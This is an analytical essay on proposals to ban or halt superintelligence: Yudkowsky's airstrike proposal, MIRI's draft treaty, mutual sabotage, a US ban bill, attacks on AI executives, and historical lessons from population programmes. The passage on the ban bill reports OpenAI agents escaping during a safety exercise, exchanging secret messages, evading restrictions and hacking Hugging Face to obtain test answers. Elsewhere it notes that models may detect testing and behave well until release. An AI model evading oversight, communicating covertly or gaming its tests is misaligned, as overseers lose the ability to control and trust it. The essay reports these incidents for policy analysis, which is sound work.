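In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, thought this was far too little. In the TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that if AI had to meet even the engineering standards of an ordinary road bridge, the whole field would have to close the next day. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, including those of governments and armies.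 States would shut down large chip clusters and track every chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to make clear that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies would accept some risk of one.

In April, Yudkowsky (2026) restated the proposal in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* and complained that opponents had invented the phrase "bombing datacenters". He distinguished lawful force, which people can predict and avoid by following the rules, from violence by individuals, which he rejected as wrong and useless. He described an airstrike as a last resort. If North Korea, with about 50 nuclear bombs, built a secret data centre, he thought the United States and China should first warn it plainly and then,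 if diplomacy failed, destroy the building with conventional weapons. He opposed any first use of nuclear weapons. He wanted the threat to be explicit because wars have started when leaders misread vague ones, as he thinks Hitler did before invading Poland and Saddam Hussein before invading Kuwait.

He is right that a state enforcing a treaty is very different from a man with a truck bomb. But his proposal also covers countries that never signed, whose governments could predict the strike but would have had no part in making the rule. As one reader of the post objected, force is also not predictable merely because a state uses it, and the police surrounding Uttawar at dawn is an example.

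The risk of war troubled people who shared Yudkowsky's fears. In a forum discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one reader objected that he was asking governments to commit themselves in advance to pre-emptive strikes, even against nuclear powers. Whether the risk could be worth running depends on a comparison. Let d be the amount by which a strike lowers the chance of extinction, and q the amount by which it raises the chance of a nuclear war. If such a war would kill half of humanity, the strike saves lives on balance only if

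d > q / 2

Suppose destroying a data centre would remove a twentieth of the risk of extinction. Someone who thinks extinction is otherwise certain gets d = 5 percentage points, and could accept up to a 10-point rise in the chance of nuclear war. Someone who accepts the survey's median of 5% gets d = 0.25 points, and could accept at most half a point. The first person could therefore justify a strike that carried a 2% risk of nuclear war, which the second would consider reckless. Counting future generations would raise both limits. But the one-twentieth estimate is as uncertain as the other figures, and by Yudkowsky's own reasoning the true reduction would be close to zero unless a ban was already working everywhere else, because other projects would continue.

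### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, turns the proposal into 14 or more articles with definitions, numbers and procedures. The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country. The treaty's main limits are on the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Its chip limits are in units of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

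| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, apart from approved exceptions |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) | Allowed only in a registered, monitored facility |
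| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |

People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train new ones like them. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, used about three times the maximum computing power permitted.

Limits on chips would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. The time it takes to fall from 10²⁴ operations to 10²² is then

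ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

and 16 H100s can perform 10²² operations in about a week. After four years of ordinary research, a small group with a legal, unregistered cluster could match a model that the treaty now bans. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips, and forbids people to fund, teach or publish the prohibited kind.

The treaty's rules for researchers would intrude most on people's lives. Governments would penalize researchers who broke them, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor their employment and place auditors in their organizations. The leading companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. A footnote suggests that governments could consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The treaty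 would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Inspectors could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country.

If a state or company still seemed to be building superintelligence, any member could take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes. The member would need credible evidence, and its action would have to be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, the action would also have to come after measures such as sanctions. The member could not seek territory or regime change. It would have to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and the treaty's Executive Council would review the action.

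These limits are much more careful than anything in Ehrlich's plan for India, but they have gaps. Under the draft, the coalition will assume that anyone who trains a model above the numerical limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so breaking a numerical rule could count as intent to create something that might destroy humanity. The Executive Council would at first consist only of the United States and China, and it acts by consensus, so either could apparently block a finding that its own strike was unjustified. A country outside the treaty would have no vote and no agreed protection against attack.

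Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the halt might last for decades and would mean giving up useful AI. One reader of Yudkowsky's TIME article estimated that a 30-year ban would result in 1.9 to 3.8 billion deaths from ageing. This assumes that only superintelligence could cure ageing and that it would do so quickly and safely. If superintelligence would instead kill everyone, the ban would cause none of those deaths. But if that forecast was wrong, the ban would harm people who would benefit from better AI in medicine. To reduce this harm, the draft exempts specialized research in fields such as drug discovery.

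### Mutual sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) relies on rival states' fear of one another rather than on their agreement to a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that a state racing to build superintelligence might dominate its rivals if it succeeded, and could get everyone killed if it lost control of the system. Its rivals would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it finished.

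Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. They called it "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state could start by spying on a rival's project and secretly spoiling its training runs. It could then attack the power supply or cooling systems and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and his colleagues thought states were already roughly in this position, and that the threat could deter an all-out race without anyone carrying it out. To make war less likely, they wanted governments to agree on the steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities and let others inspect them.

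The comparison with nuclear weapons is useful but imperfect, because a state that retaliates against a nuclear attack can see what it is responding to, while a state that sabotages a training run is guessing what the run will produce. A dangerous run may look ordinary from outside. A state that waits for certainty may act too late, but one that acts early may start a war over a run that posed no danger. Rivals who expect sabotage also have a reason to bury or hide their data centres, which would make spying harder. Hendrycks and his co-authors can reply that deterrence works without perfect information, since expecting to be caught may be enough to make a government hold back.

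The threat of sabotage is more worrying than MIRI's treaty in one respect. The state that feels threatened decides for itself when to attack, and no one reviews the decision. But the treaty relies on a similar threat. Scher and colleagues want chips concentrated in known facilities partly because members could then disable the chips more easily. Hendrycks and his co-authors want such facilities to be far from cities. Scher and colleagues don't ask for this because they think members could probably shut the facilities down with little harm to people nearby.

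### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an American ban on developing or deploying superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary, also proposes a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set safety rules and can review models. A person who broke or evaded the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves it. The United States would also seek agreements with other countries and use export controls. The summary doesn't mention military force.

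The definition of superintelligence covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as those that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part sets a far lower bar than exceeding people in nearly every field, and a prosecutor could argue that the best current models already meet it. Because violators could face 20 years in prison, Congress would need to write a much clearer rule.

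The sponsors pointed to recent accidents. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, reports that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to evade their restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents had escaped during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. The incident is good evidence that a leading company could not contain its own systems. It is weaker evidence for the forecast of extinction, because the agents were cheating on a test. It also supports strict rules on testing and containment at least as well as it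 supports a permanent ban.

Reports differed on whether Sanders had formally introduced the bill. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that he had introduced it that day, but his office called it "forthcoming", and Axios noted that the full text was not yet out. The bill had not become law by early December.

### Draconian means and arms control

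The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known general objection to such proposals in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and think people can keep control of it with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes. They oppose non-proliferation, which means keeping powerful AI out of most people's hands, because many people already know how to build it and the cost keeps falling. A government would need draconian powers to stop them all. Restricting AI to a few organizations would also concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few systems that might fail. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening defences so that society can withstand misuse and accidents.

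MIRI's own figures support part of this. If the computation needed for a given model really falls by two-thirds a year, inspectors must either search for ever smaller clusters or stop the research that causes the fall. Scher and colleagues accept this, and say that monitoring ordinary people's computers would be morally undesirable even if it worked. But they argue that governments can still avoid such monitoring because a few companies control the supply of AI chips. One Dutch firm makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese firm makes about 90% of those chips. Their argument is strong for the next few years but weaker for the decades that the halt might last.

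They also doubt that defences would keep up with attacks, since someone could release an engineered virus before anyone had a vaccine. Their objection is more basic for superintelligence, because resilience means recovering from a disaster and recovery from extinction is impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept that superintelligence would escape human control, so the two sides disagree mainly about the forecast. But Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, and the premises of the emergency argument don't include this harm.

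Scher and colleagues respond to the objection that the treaty would help authoritarian governments by arguing that the present course is more dangerous, because superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. This danger arises only if someone manages to control the system, which they think is unlikely. Someone unsure whether control is possible can reasonably fear both losing control of the system and a few people controlling it, but the argument doesn't show that the treaty's own powers are safe. The officials who track researchers would have those powers whether or not anyone was close to building superintelligence.

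Defenders of these proposals also point out that arms control already relies on inspection and force. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, and few people consider it tyrannical. Only nine countries have the bomb today, though Yudkowsky recalls that some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting it. He argues that a ban on building secret data centres worth billions would add very little to the list of things most people may not do.

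This answer works well for inspections but is less convincing for force, because the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not permit members to bomb each other. States have attacked nuclear programmes anyway, and MIRI's draft lists several cases as precedents, including the American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran in June 2025. Scher and colleagues sensibly warn that a precedent shows only that such action is possible. An attack may also backfire. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein's government began a larger and more secret effort to build a bomb. Four countries also acquired nuclear weapons despite the treaty. The world has survived that failure rate, but MIRI thinks it could not survive the same rate with superintelligence.

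### Testing, disclosure and liability

Most proposals for making AI safer require no extraordinary powers. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to test their most powerful general models for serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the level at which MIRI would ban training. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and protects employees who report dangers. Even Bostrom suggested starting with limited measures, such as background checks for staff in some biology laboratories. Companies that break rules like these can expect fines and court proceedings.

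Liability law is milder still. It makes a developer pay for the harm its product does to others, much as a charge on each extra child would have made parents pay for the burden on everyone else. But a company can pay no more than it owns, and after extinction nobody could sue. Testing is also limited, because Yudkowsky notes that the latest models can usually detect it, so a dangerous system might behave well until its developer releases it. These are serious reasons for people who expect superintelligence soon to think ordinary regulation would not be enough.

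Supporters of a treaty backed by force still have to show that it would do better than the alternatives. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book step by step and finds it much less complete on this point than on the danger itself. Even if superintelligence would cause a catastrophe, governments need separate reasons to believe that this treaty is the best way to prevent one and that they must adopt it now. Scher and colleagues do argue for acting early, because chips are spreading and training methods are improving. They think the treaty would probably work if governments adopted it soon and had the will to enforce it, though they admit its success is hard to predict.

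## Whether AI extinction forecasts lead people to extreme acts

Some critics of these proposals object to the forecast of extinction itself. They think people who believe it will do terrible things, as governments did when they feared overpopulation.

### The comparison with Ehrlich

Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) made this charge within days of Yudkowsky's article in TIME. The essay, from a newsletter about past panics over new technology, portrays Ehrlich and Yudkowsky as fatalists who impressed academics, predicted doom and would never admit a mistake. It argues that the governments of India and China adopted Ehrlich's ideas, leading to forced sterilization and the one-child policy, and that there are "grim echoes" of this in Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes.

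India had population targets before Ehrlich's book was published. Alarm about population growth helped to build the programme that Sanjay Gandhi took over, but it doesn't explain why he used force when he did. The population cases therefore support a weaker charge, that alarm can give officials a reason to use force and some of the means to do it.

The essay also treats Ehrlich's failure as a reason to expect Yudkowsky to fail. Ehrlich's failure is a fair reason to distrust confident predictions of doom, but the harvests of the 1970s are not evidence about AI. The essay argues that computers beat people at chess because chess, unlike the real world, is a bounded game that they can practise millions of times. This argument has aged badly, since AI has moved far beyond games and in 2026 helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Part of it still holds, because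 computers can't check most real-world decisions the way they can check a proof.

The essay is more convincing when it asks how long the world would have to last before Yudkowsky admitted he was wrong. His main forecast has no date, because it concerns what will happen if someone builds superintelligence. He also gave children conceived in 2022 only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. They will reach that age in about 2028, but the phrase is so vague that their survival would barely show that he was wrong.

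Other critics say that violence follows logically from believing the forecast. They argue that if a few companies are about to kill everyone, attacking those companies would defend other people, so anyone who claims to believe the forecast but stays peaceful must not really believe it. Yudkowsky attributes this argument mostly to opponents of AI regulation, who use it to discredit the forecast.

### The incidents of 2025 and 2026

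On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices. WIRED reported that the company believed a man from Stop AI, a protest group that wants to ban superintelligence, had expressed interest in physically harming its staff. Stop AI said the man, one of its founders, had renounced nonviolence and assaulted another member who refused to give him access to the group's funds. It expelled him and warned the police. He did not attack the offices that day.

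Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to a gate but injured nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters later that morning. FBI agent Alexis Villalobos's *Criminal Complaint* (2026) alleges that Moreno-Gama told security staff he was there to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

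Officers found a document that Moreno-Gama had apparently written. According to Villalobos, it listed the names and addresses of AI executives, directors and investors, and one part was about "our impending extinction". The writer said he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that he had to lead by example if he was going to urge others to commit crimes. If Moreno-Gama wrote this, he clearly connected the forecast with the attack. But Villalobos included only the facts needed for an arrest warrant, so the affidavit is not a full account of Moreno-Gama's motives.

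Moreno-Gama faces two federal charges and eight state ones, including two counts of attempted murder. The state charges carry sentences of 19 years to life. Federal prosecutors said they would treat the attacks as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he meant to change public policy or coerce officials (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May (Newsday, 2026).

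His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had a history of autism and mental illness and had acted in an acute crisis. She called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). His parents said he had never harmed anyone and had only recently begun to have mental health problems. But the district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said there was no evidence of mental illness and that he "understood what he believed his mission to be", according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*.

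Jenkins said this before a judge ordered a mental health evaluation in May, and her position is now harder to defend. At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a judge suspends a prosecution while the defendant receives treatment. Ward said Moreno-Gama had been in acute psychosis at the time of the attack, but that the defence was not seeking diversion for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

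His links to activist groups are much less clear. Ward said he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post about the attack had heard that both Stop AI and Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt to the training of more powerful systems, had rejected his open interest in violence. This is hearsay, though it would fit with how Stop AI treated its own founder. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel on his behalf, and thought she might have helped him. The call is very weak evidence of a conspiracy.

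### Yudkowsky's case against violence

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky responded to the attack by pointing out that a forecast isn't false because someone might use it to justify violence. In 1945, many people feared that nuclear weapons would spread to every country and that someone would then use them. They worked for international controls rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines to prove their fear was sincere, because such attacks would not have stopped the spread.

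Yudkowsky argued that violence against AI companies would be equally useless. If the head of a leading AI laboratory tried to shut it down, the owners would replace him, and if a government ruined one company, others would buy the chips it would have used. Preventing one coal-fired power station slightly reduces global warming, but by his reasoning, shutting down 5% of AI research would save no one and only slightly delay everyone's death.

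This is an attack on the fourth premise of the emergency argument, that the drastic measure would work. In numbers, the benefit of an act is

expected lives saved = 8.2 billion × fall in the chance of extinction

An attack that leaves the chance of extinction unchanged saves nobody, however certain the attacker is that extinction is coming. Yudkowsky compared such an attacker to a parent who kills puppies because their child has cancer.

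He also thought violence would make a treaty less likely, because it frightens people and loses a movement the sympathy of politicians. He thought lawful force frightens people less because they can avoid it. He cited statistics showing that nonviolent movements succeed more often. The best-known figures come from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Most of those campaigns aimed to overthrow a government or end an occupation, so the findings are only a rough guide to a campaign against an industry. A commenter who had reviewed research on protests was 80% confident that violent protests don't work, but only 40% confident that they backfire.

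This argument relies more on violence being ineffective than on its being wrong. Yudkowsky chose this deliberately, writing that some readers would find a moral appeal unconvincing, whereas "It would not work" was an answer for everyone. But it isn't an answer for someone who has convinced himself that violence would work. Another commenter suspected that the attacker had thought getting rid of Altman would gain time. With eight billion lives at stake, a man who believes he has lowered the risk by one in a billion will think he has saved eight people. He can't estimate a change that small, or even know that he hasn't raised the risk by setting back a treaty, so he needs a reason not to attack people that doesn't depend on his own estimates.

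Yudkowsky had offered such a reason in a 2008 essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He argued that people evolved to believe sincerely that they are breaking the rules for everyone's good when they are really serving themselves. Someone who finds a convincing case for harming an innocent person should therefore suspect his own reasoning and keep to the rule, even if he can't find the mistake. This is still an argument about consequences, since the reason for keeping to the rule is that people who follow it do less harm. But it is a much better answer to a would-be attacker, because it gives him a reason to see his own certainty as a warning sign. An even simpler answer is that Altman has a right not to have someone set fire to his home, whatever effect the fire would have on AI.

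The 2008 argument also applies to governments. Indian officials with quotas could believe they were helping the poor while they protected their own jobs. Officials deciding whether to bomb a data centre could deceive themselves in the same way, so making the rules public would not by itself make their judgement reliable.

People who publicize the forecast might share some blame for violence, even if violence is always wrong. Yudkowsky accepted that leaders have a duty to ask their followers to be peaceful, and said they were "begging" them to be. He said leaders could not succeed every time, given how common mental illness is, and should not stop discussing the danger in case a disturbed person reacts badly. He also accused some accelerationists, people who want AI to advance faster, of taunting believers to turn violent because an attack would help the accelerationists' side. He added that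 these accelerationists were "bad apples and not a bad barrel", and reasonably wanted his own side to be judged the same way.

### The forecast as a reason to build AI first

In February 2015 Altman himself wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". They and others founded OpenAI that December.

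In November 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander defended a more cautious version of this idea in *Against SURA*. The letters stand for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the view that people who think their AI company is recklessly building something that could end the world should resign and warn the press and governments. Alexander opposed this because he wanted to keep open what he called "plan C". Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarized the plan in four steps:

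1. The companies that take safety seriously race ahead and widen their lead.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves.
3. They devote all their effort to making one system safe.
4. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum who had admired Alexander since his teens, thought plan C was much the same as the openly nationalistic calls to win the AI race, because both would have the "good guys" build powerful AI before the bad guys do. He argued against Alexander using one of Alexander's older essays, which described violence as a "symmetric weapon", equally useful to good and bad people, while logical debate favours people who are right. Buterin argued that racing is symmetric too, since any company can decide that it is the responsible one.

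A simple example shows why this matters. Suppose a careful company would reach dangerous AI in 36 months and its nearest rival in 42, which leaves six months for safety work. If only the careful company speeds up, and cuts its time by a third, then

lead = 42 − 24 = 18 months

But if the rival reacts by cutting its own time by a third, then

lead = 28 − 24 = 4 months

and dangerous AI arrives a year sooner as well. Plan C therefore depends heavily on rivals being unable or unwilling to respond.

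Buterin goes too far in treating the two plans as practically identical, because a promise to pause could matter a great deal if the companies kept it. Outsiders would have to trust that promise, though, since a company following plan C would behave like any other company in the race until the pause. Alexander's side has a good point that other researchers would replace anyone who resigned, and Yudkowsky agrees, even though he wants a treaty and not a race. Buterin could answer that public resignations are meant to persuade governments, which can stop everyone at once.

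Plan C also argues from an emergency, and the drastic measure it proposes is building AI first. People who share the forecast have used it to justify a treaty, resignation, a race and, if the allegations are true, an attempted murder. The forecast alone can't explain why they chose such different actions.

### What the incidents can show about cause

Two incidents are too few to measure how often the forecast leads to violence. If one American adult in ten expects AI to cause human extinction, that is about 27 million people, and two violent ones would be roughly one in 13 million. Even if the belief had made each of them a hundred times more likely to turn violent, nearly all of them would still be harmless. The low rate does count against the claim that violence follows logically from the belief, unless almost everyone who holds it is insincere or too afraid to act.

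The abortion debate in the United States offers a longer record. Millions of Americans believe abortion kills a child, and critics could equally say that this belief logically commits them to violence. Attackers who opposed abortion have killed 11 people since 1993, according to the National Abortion Federation. Very few people who hold the belief have attacked anyone, but without it, it is hard to explain why the killers chose clinics and doctors.

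The document in the Altman case suggests something similar. Psychosis might explain why a young man became violent, and the forecast might explain why he went to the home of an AI executive, so the prosecution and the defence could both be partly right about his motives. Nobody can say that the forecast caused the attack without knowing what he would have done if he had never heard it. He might have attacked nobody, or fixed on another enemy. Researchers could learn more by comparing people who believe the forecast with similar people who don't, but they would need far more than two cases.

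Hostility to AI also has other sources. Polls show that most Americans are pessimistic about AI's future effects, generally because of more immediate worries about jobs and human relationships (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). An attack on an AI company is therefore evidence of the extinction forecast's influence only if something else connects the two. In Moreno-Gama's case, the document connects them. The case of the Stop AI founder is weaker evidence because the only violence his group described was an assault during a dispute over money.

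## Safeguards drawn from the population programmes

India's planners had plenty of evidence that the population was growing, but very little that sterilizing millions of people in a year would slow it. A government considering drastic action on AI could avoid that mistake by asking for separate evidence that the measure would work. Other failures of the population programmes suggest rules about who checks the forecast, how long a measure lasts and who can stop it.

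### Whether the measure would work

The value of a drastic measure is roughly

net benefit = p × s × L − H

where p is the chance of the catastrophe, s is the share of that risk the measure would remove, L is the loss avoided, and H is the harm the measure does, including any backlash. Suppose the catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people and the measure would cost five million lives:

| Chance of catastrophe | Share of risk removed | Expected lives saved | Net benefit (lives) |
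|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 16.4 million | +11.4 million |
| 1% | 2% | 1.6 million | −3.4 million |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | −5 million |

No forecast can justify a measure that removes none of the risk, and some measures can increase it. Bombing a data centre might lead a government to build a hidden one with fewer precautions, much as Iraq hid its nuclear weapons programme after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. If the bombing raises the risk by a given proportion, it does more harm the more likely the catastrophe already is.

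Governments can sometimes get evidence about s before they commit themselves. Health workers in Matlab visited only about half the villages, so researchers could see what the visits achieved. Nobody can run a trial of a worldwide ban on superintelligence, but officials could test inspectors by hiding a cluster of chips for them to find. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2024), a critique of research on human extinction, says there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States, which is a bad sign for Bostrom's "freedom tags". The paper also calls on researchers to count "response risk", the danger that a response itself creates, as climate scientists already do.

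The sum stops being useful when L is large enough. Cremer and Kemp cite an argument of Bostrom's in which 10⁵⁴ people might live in the future. Even with only a 1% chance that this figure is right, the expected number is 10⁵². A measure that killed a billion people would then have a net benefit if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than

10⁹ / 10⁵² = 10⁻⁴³

Nobody could tell such a small reduction from zero, or from an increase. Philosophers call a similar problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger claims to be a wizard and promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the promised reward is so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

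Cremer and Kemp suggest ignoring dangers that fall below some threshold of plausibility. This doesn't solve the problem for AI, because someone can have good reasons to think the danger is likely and still be guessing about whether a particular measure would reduce it. Some people therefore set limits that no estimate of the benefits may override, such as a rule that the state never operates on people by force. One can imagine cases in which breaking such a limit would save more lives. But the people who estimate the benefits are often the people who want the measure, and a limit that a large enough estimate could override would not have restrained the officials who surrounded Uttawar.

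### Outside review of the forecast

Song Jian's most alarming projection assumed that Chinese women were having more children than they already were, and any demographer who saw its assumptions could have pointed this out. The social scientists at Chengdu argued for caution, but they had much less standing than Song, a missile scientist who used a computer. Outside reviewers therefore need access to the model and enough standing that the government has to answer them.

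AI forecasts are harder to review because most of them have no equations to check. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that a researcher resigning from the AI company Anthropic had jolted some members of Congress that September. The researcher said that the people who build AI sincerely think it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Their belief is a good reason to investigate, but Congress also needs evidence that outsiders can examine, such as how often models escape from test environments. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that companies publish regular risk reports and hire independent evaluators.

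On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress to put such ideas into law. The draft would let a company pay its own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). This rule is sensible, but a company that can choose its evaluator doesn't need to pay for a particular result. Hashim (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. He quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. The main rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set standards for evaluators.

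### The Siracusa tests

In spring 1984, the AAICJ, an American lawyers' association, convened 31 experts in international law in Siracusa, Sicily, to discuss when governments may restrict the rights in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty. The resulting *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (UN Economic and Social Council, 1985) are an expert reading of the treaty and are not binding in themselves.

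Under the Principles, any limit on a right must meet a pressing need, be proportionate to its aim and use no more restrictive means than the aim requires. The state has to prove this. Suspending rights in an emergency takes much more:

- The danger must be actual or imminent and threaten the life of the nation. Fear of a "potential danger" is not enough, and neither are economic difficulties.
- The legislature must review the measures promptly and periodically, and the government's own judgement is not conclusive.
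- The government must end the measures as soon as it can, restore all rights and compensate people who suffered injustice.
- Some rights can never be suspended, including the right to life and freedom from cruel or degrading treatment.

India joined the treaty in 1979, too late for it to apply to the Emergency, but the sterilization campaign would have failed nearly every test. Famine was not imminent, because India had just brought in its largest harvest. Officials in Haryana rejected a less restrictive method when they refused to exempt people whose spouse had an IUD. The government could stop the campaign within weeks, but it had no reliable way to restore the fertility of the men it had sterilized.

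Bostrom's surveillance system would also fail the test of imminence if a government built it before anyone knew of a specific danger. Most AI regulation doesn't have to meet this test, because a government can make companies evaluate their models or register their data centres without suspending anyone's basic rights. The chip limits in MIRI's draft treaty are ordinary regulation, but its ban on publishing certain research restricts free expression, so governments would have to show that the chip limits alone were not enough. The Principles concern how a state treats people under its own authority, so they offer little guidance on airstrikes in other countries.

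The rule about less restrictive means gives governments a reason to consider resilience first. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls for a broad range of defences against AI risks. It treats alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as only one of these, and resilience as the most neglected. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) also asked governments to invest in making biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, draws a comparison with fire safety, on which the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year by 2014. That money went to such things as better materials, building rules and detection, not to making matches safe.

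In the population cases, high-yielding wheat and Maharashtra's public works provided resilience. They saved people from hunger without controlling how many children anyone had, and they would have been worth having even if Ehrlich's forecast was wrong. Defences against engineered viruses have the same advantage, because many also work against natural ones. But resilience can take years to build and is no help after extinction, so people who expect superintelligence soon can accept all of this and still want a ban.

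A time limit might have helped in China. The leaders kept the one-child policy for 35 years, although surveys had shown fertility below replacement by the early 1990s. If the policy had expired every five years, officials would have had to justify renewing it despite those surveys. A halt to AI training is easier to reverse than a sterilization, but it could still do permanent harm if people died waiting for a medicine that AI would have helped to find.

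Expiry dates can do harm too. If the danger from superintelligence lasts for decades, a ban could lapse merely because a legislature was deadlocked. Automatic expiry therefore suits powers over individuals, such as monitoring researchers' employment, better than it suits limits on chips.

### Targets, courts and critics

The governments that met in Cairo agreed not to give health workers client quotas, and the same rule should apply to anyone policing AI. In the earlier example of Bostrom's system, officers would deal with a hundred innocent people for each real attacker. If their superiors expected 20 detentions a month, they could easily find 20 people to detain. It would be safer to judge inspectors on how many planted violations they found, since they could not improve that score by accusing innocent people.

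Even good rules need someone outside the programme who can enforce them. An election ended forced sterilization in India after the government had silenced the courts and the press, and in Peru journalists, women's groups and the ombudsman exposed the abuses. Chinese villagers had none of these protections. Cremer and Kemp worry that fear of extinction would give governments an excellent excuse to remove such checks. They say the nuclear threat led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack and to build a system of secrecy that weakened democratic control of the military. They also cite a study of natural disasters which found more deaths where governments had used more emergency powers, even after adjusting for the size of the disaster. But governments may simply use more powers when a disaster is worse in ways the study did not measure.

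Courts can still restrain a government in disputes over AI. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (September 2026) reported that a court had struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic.

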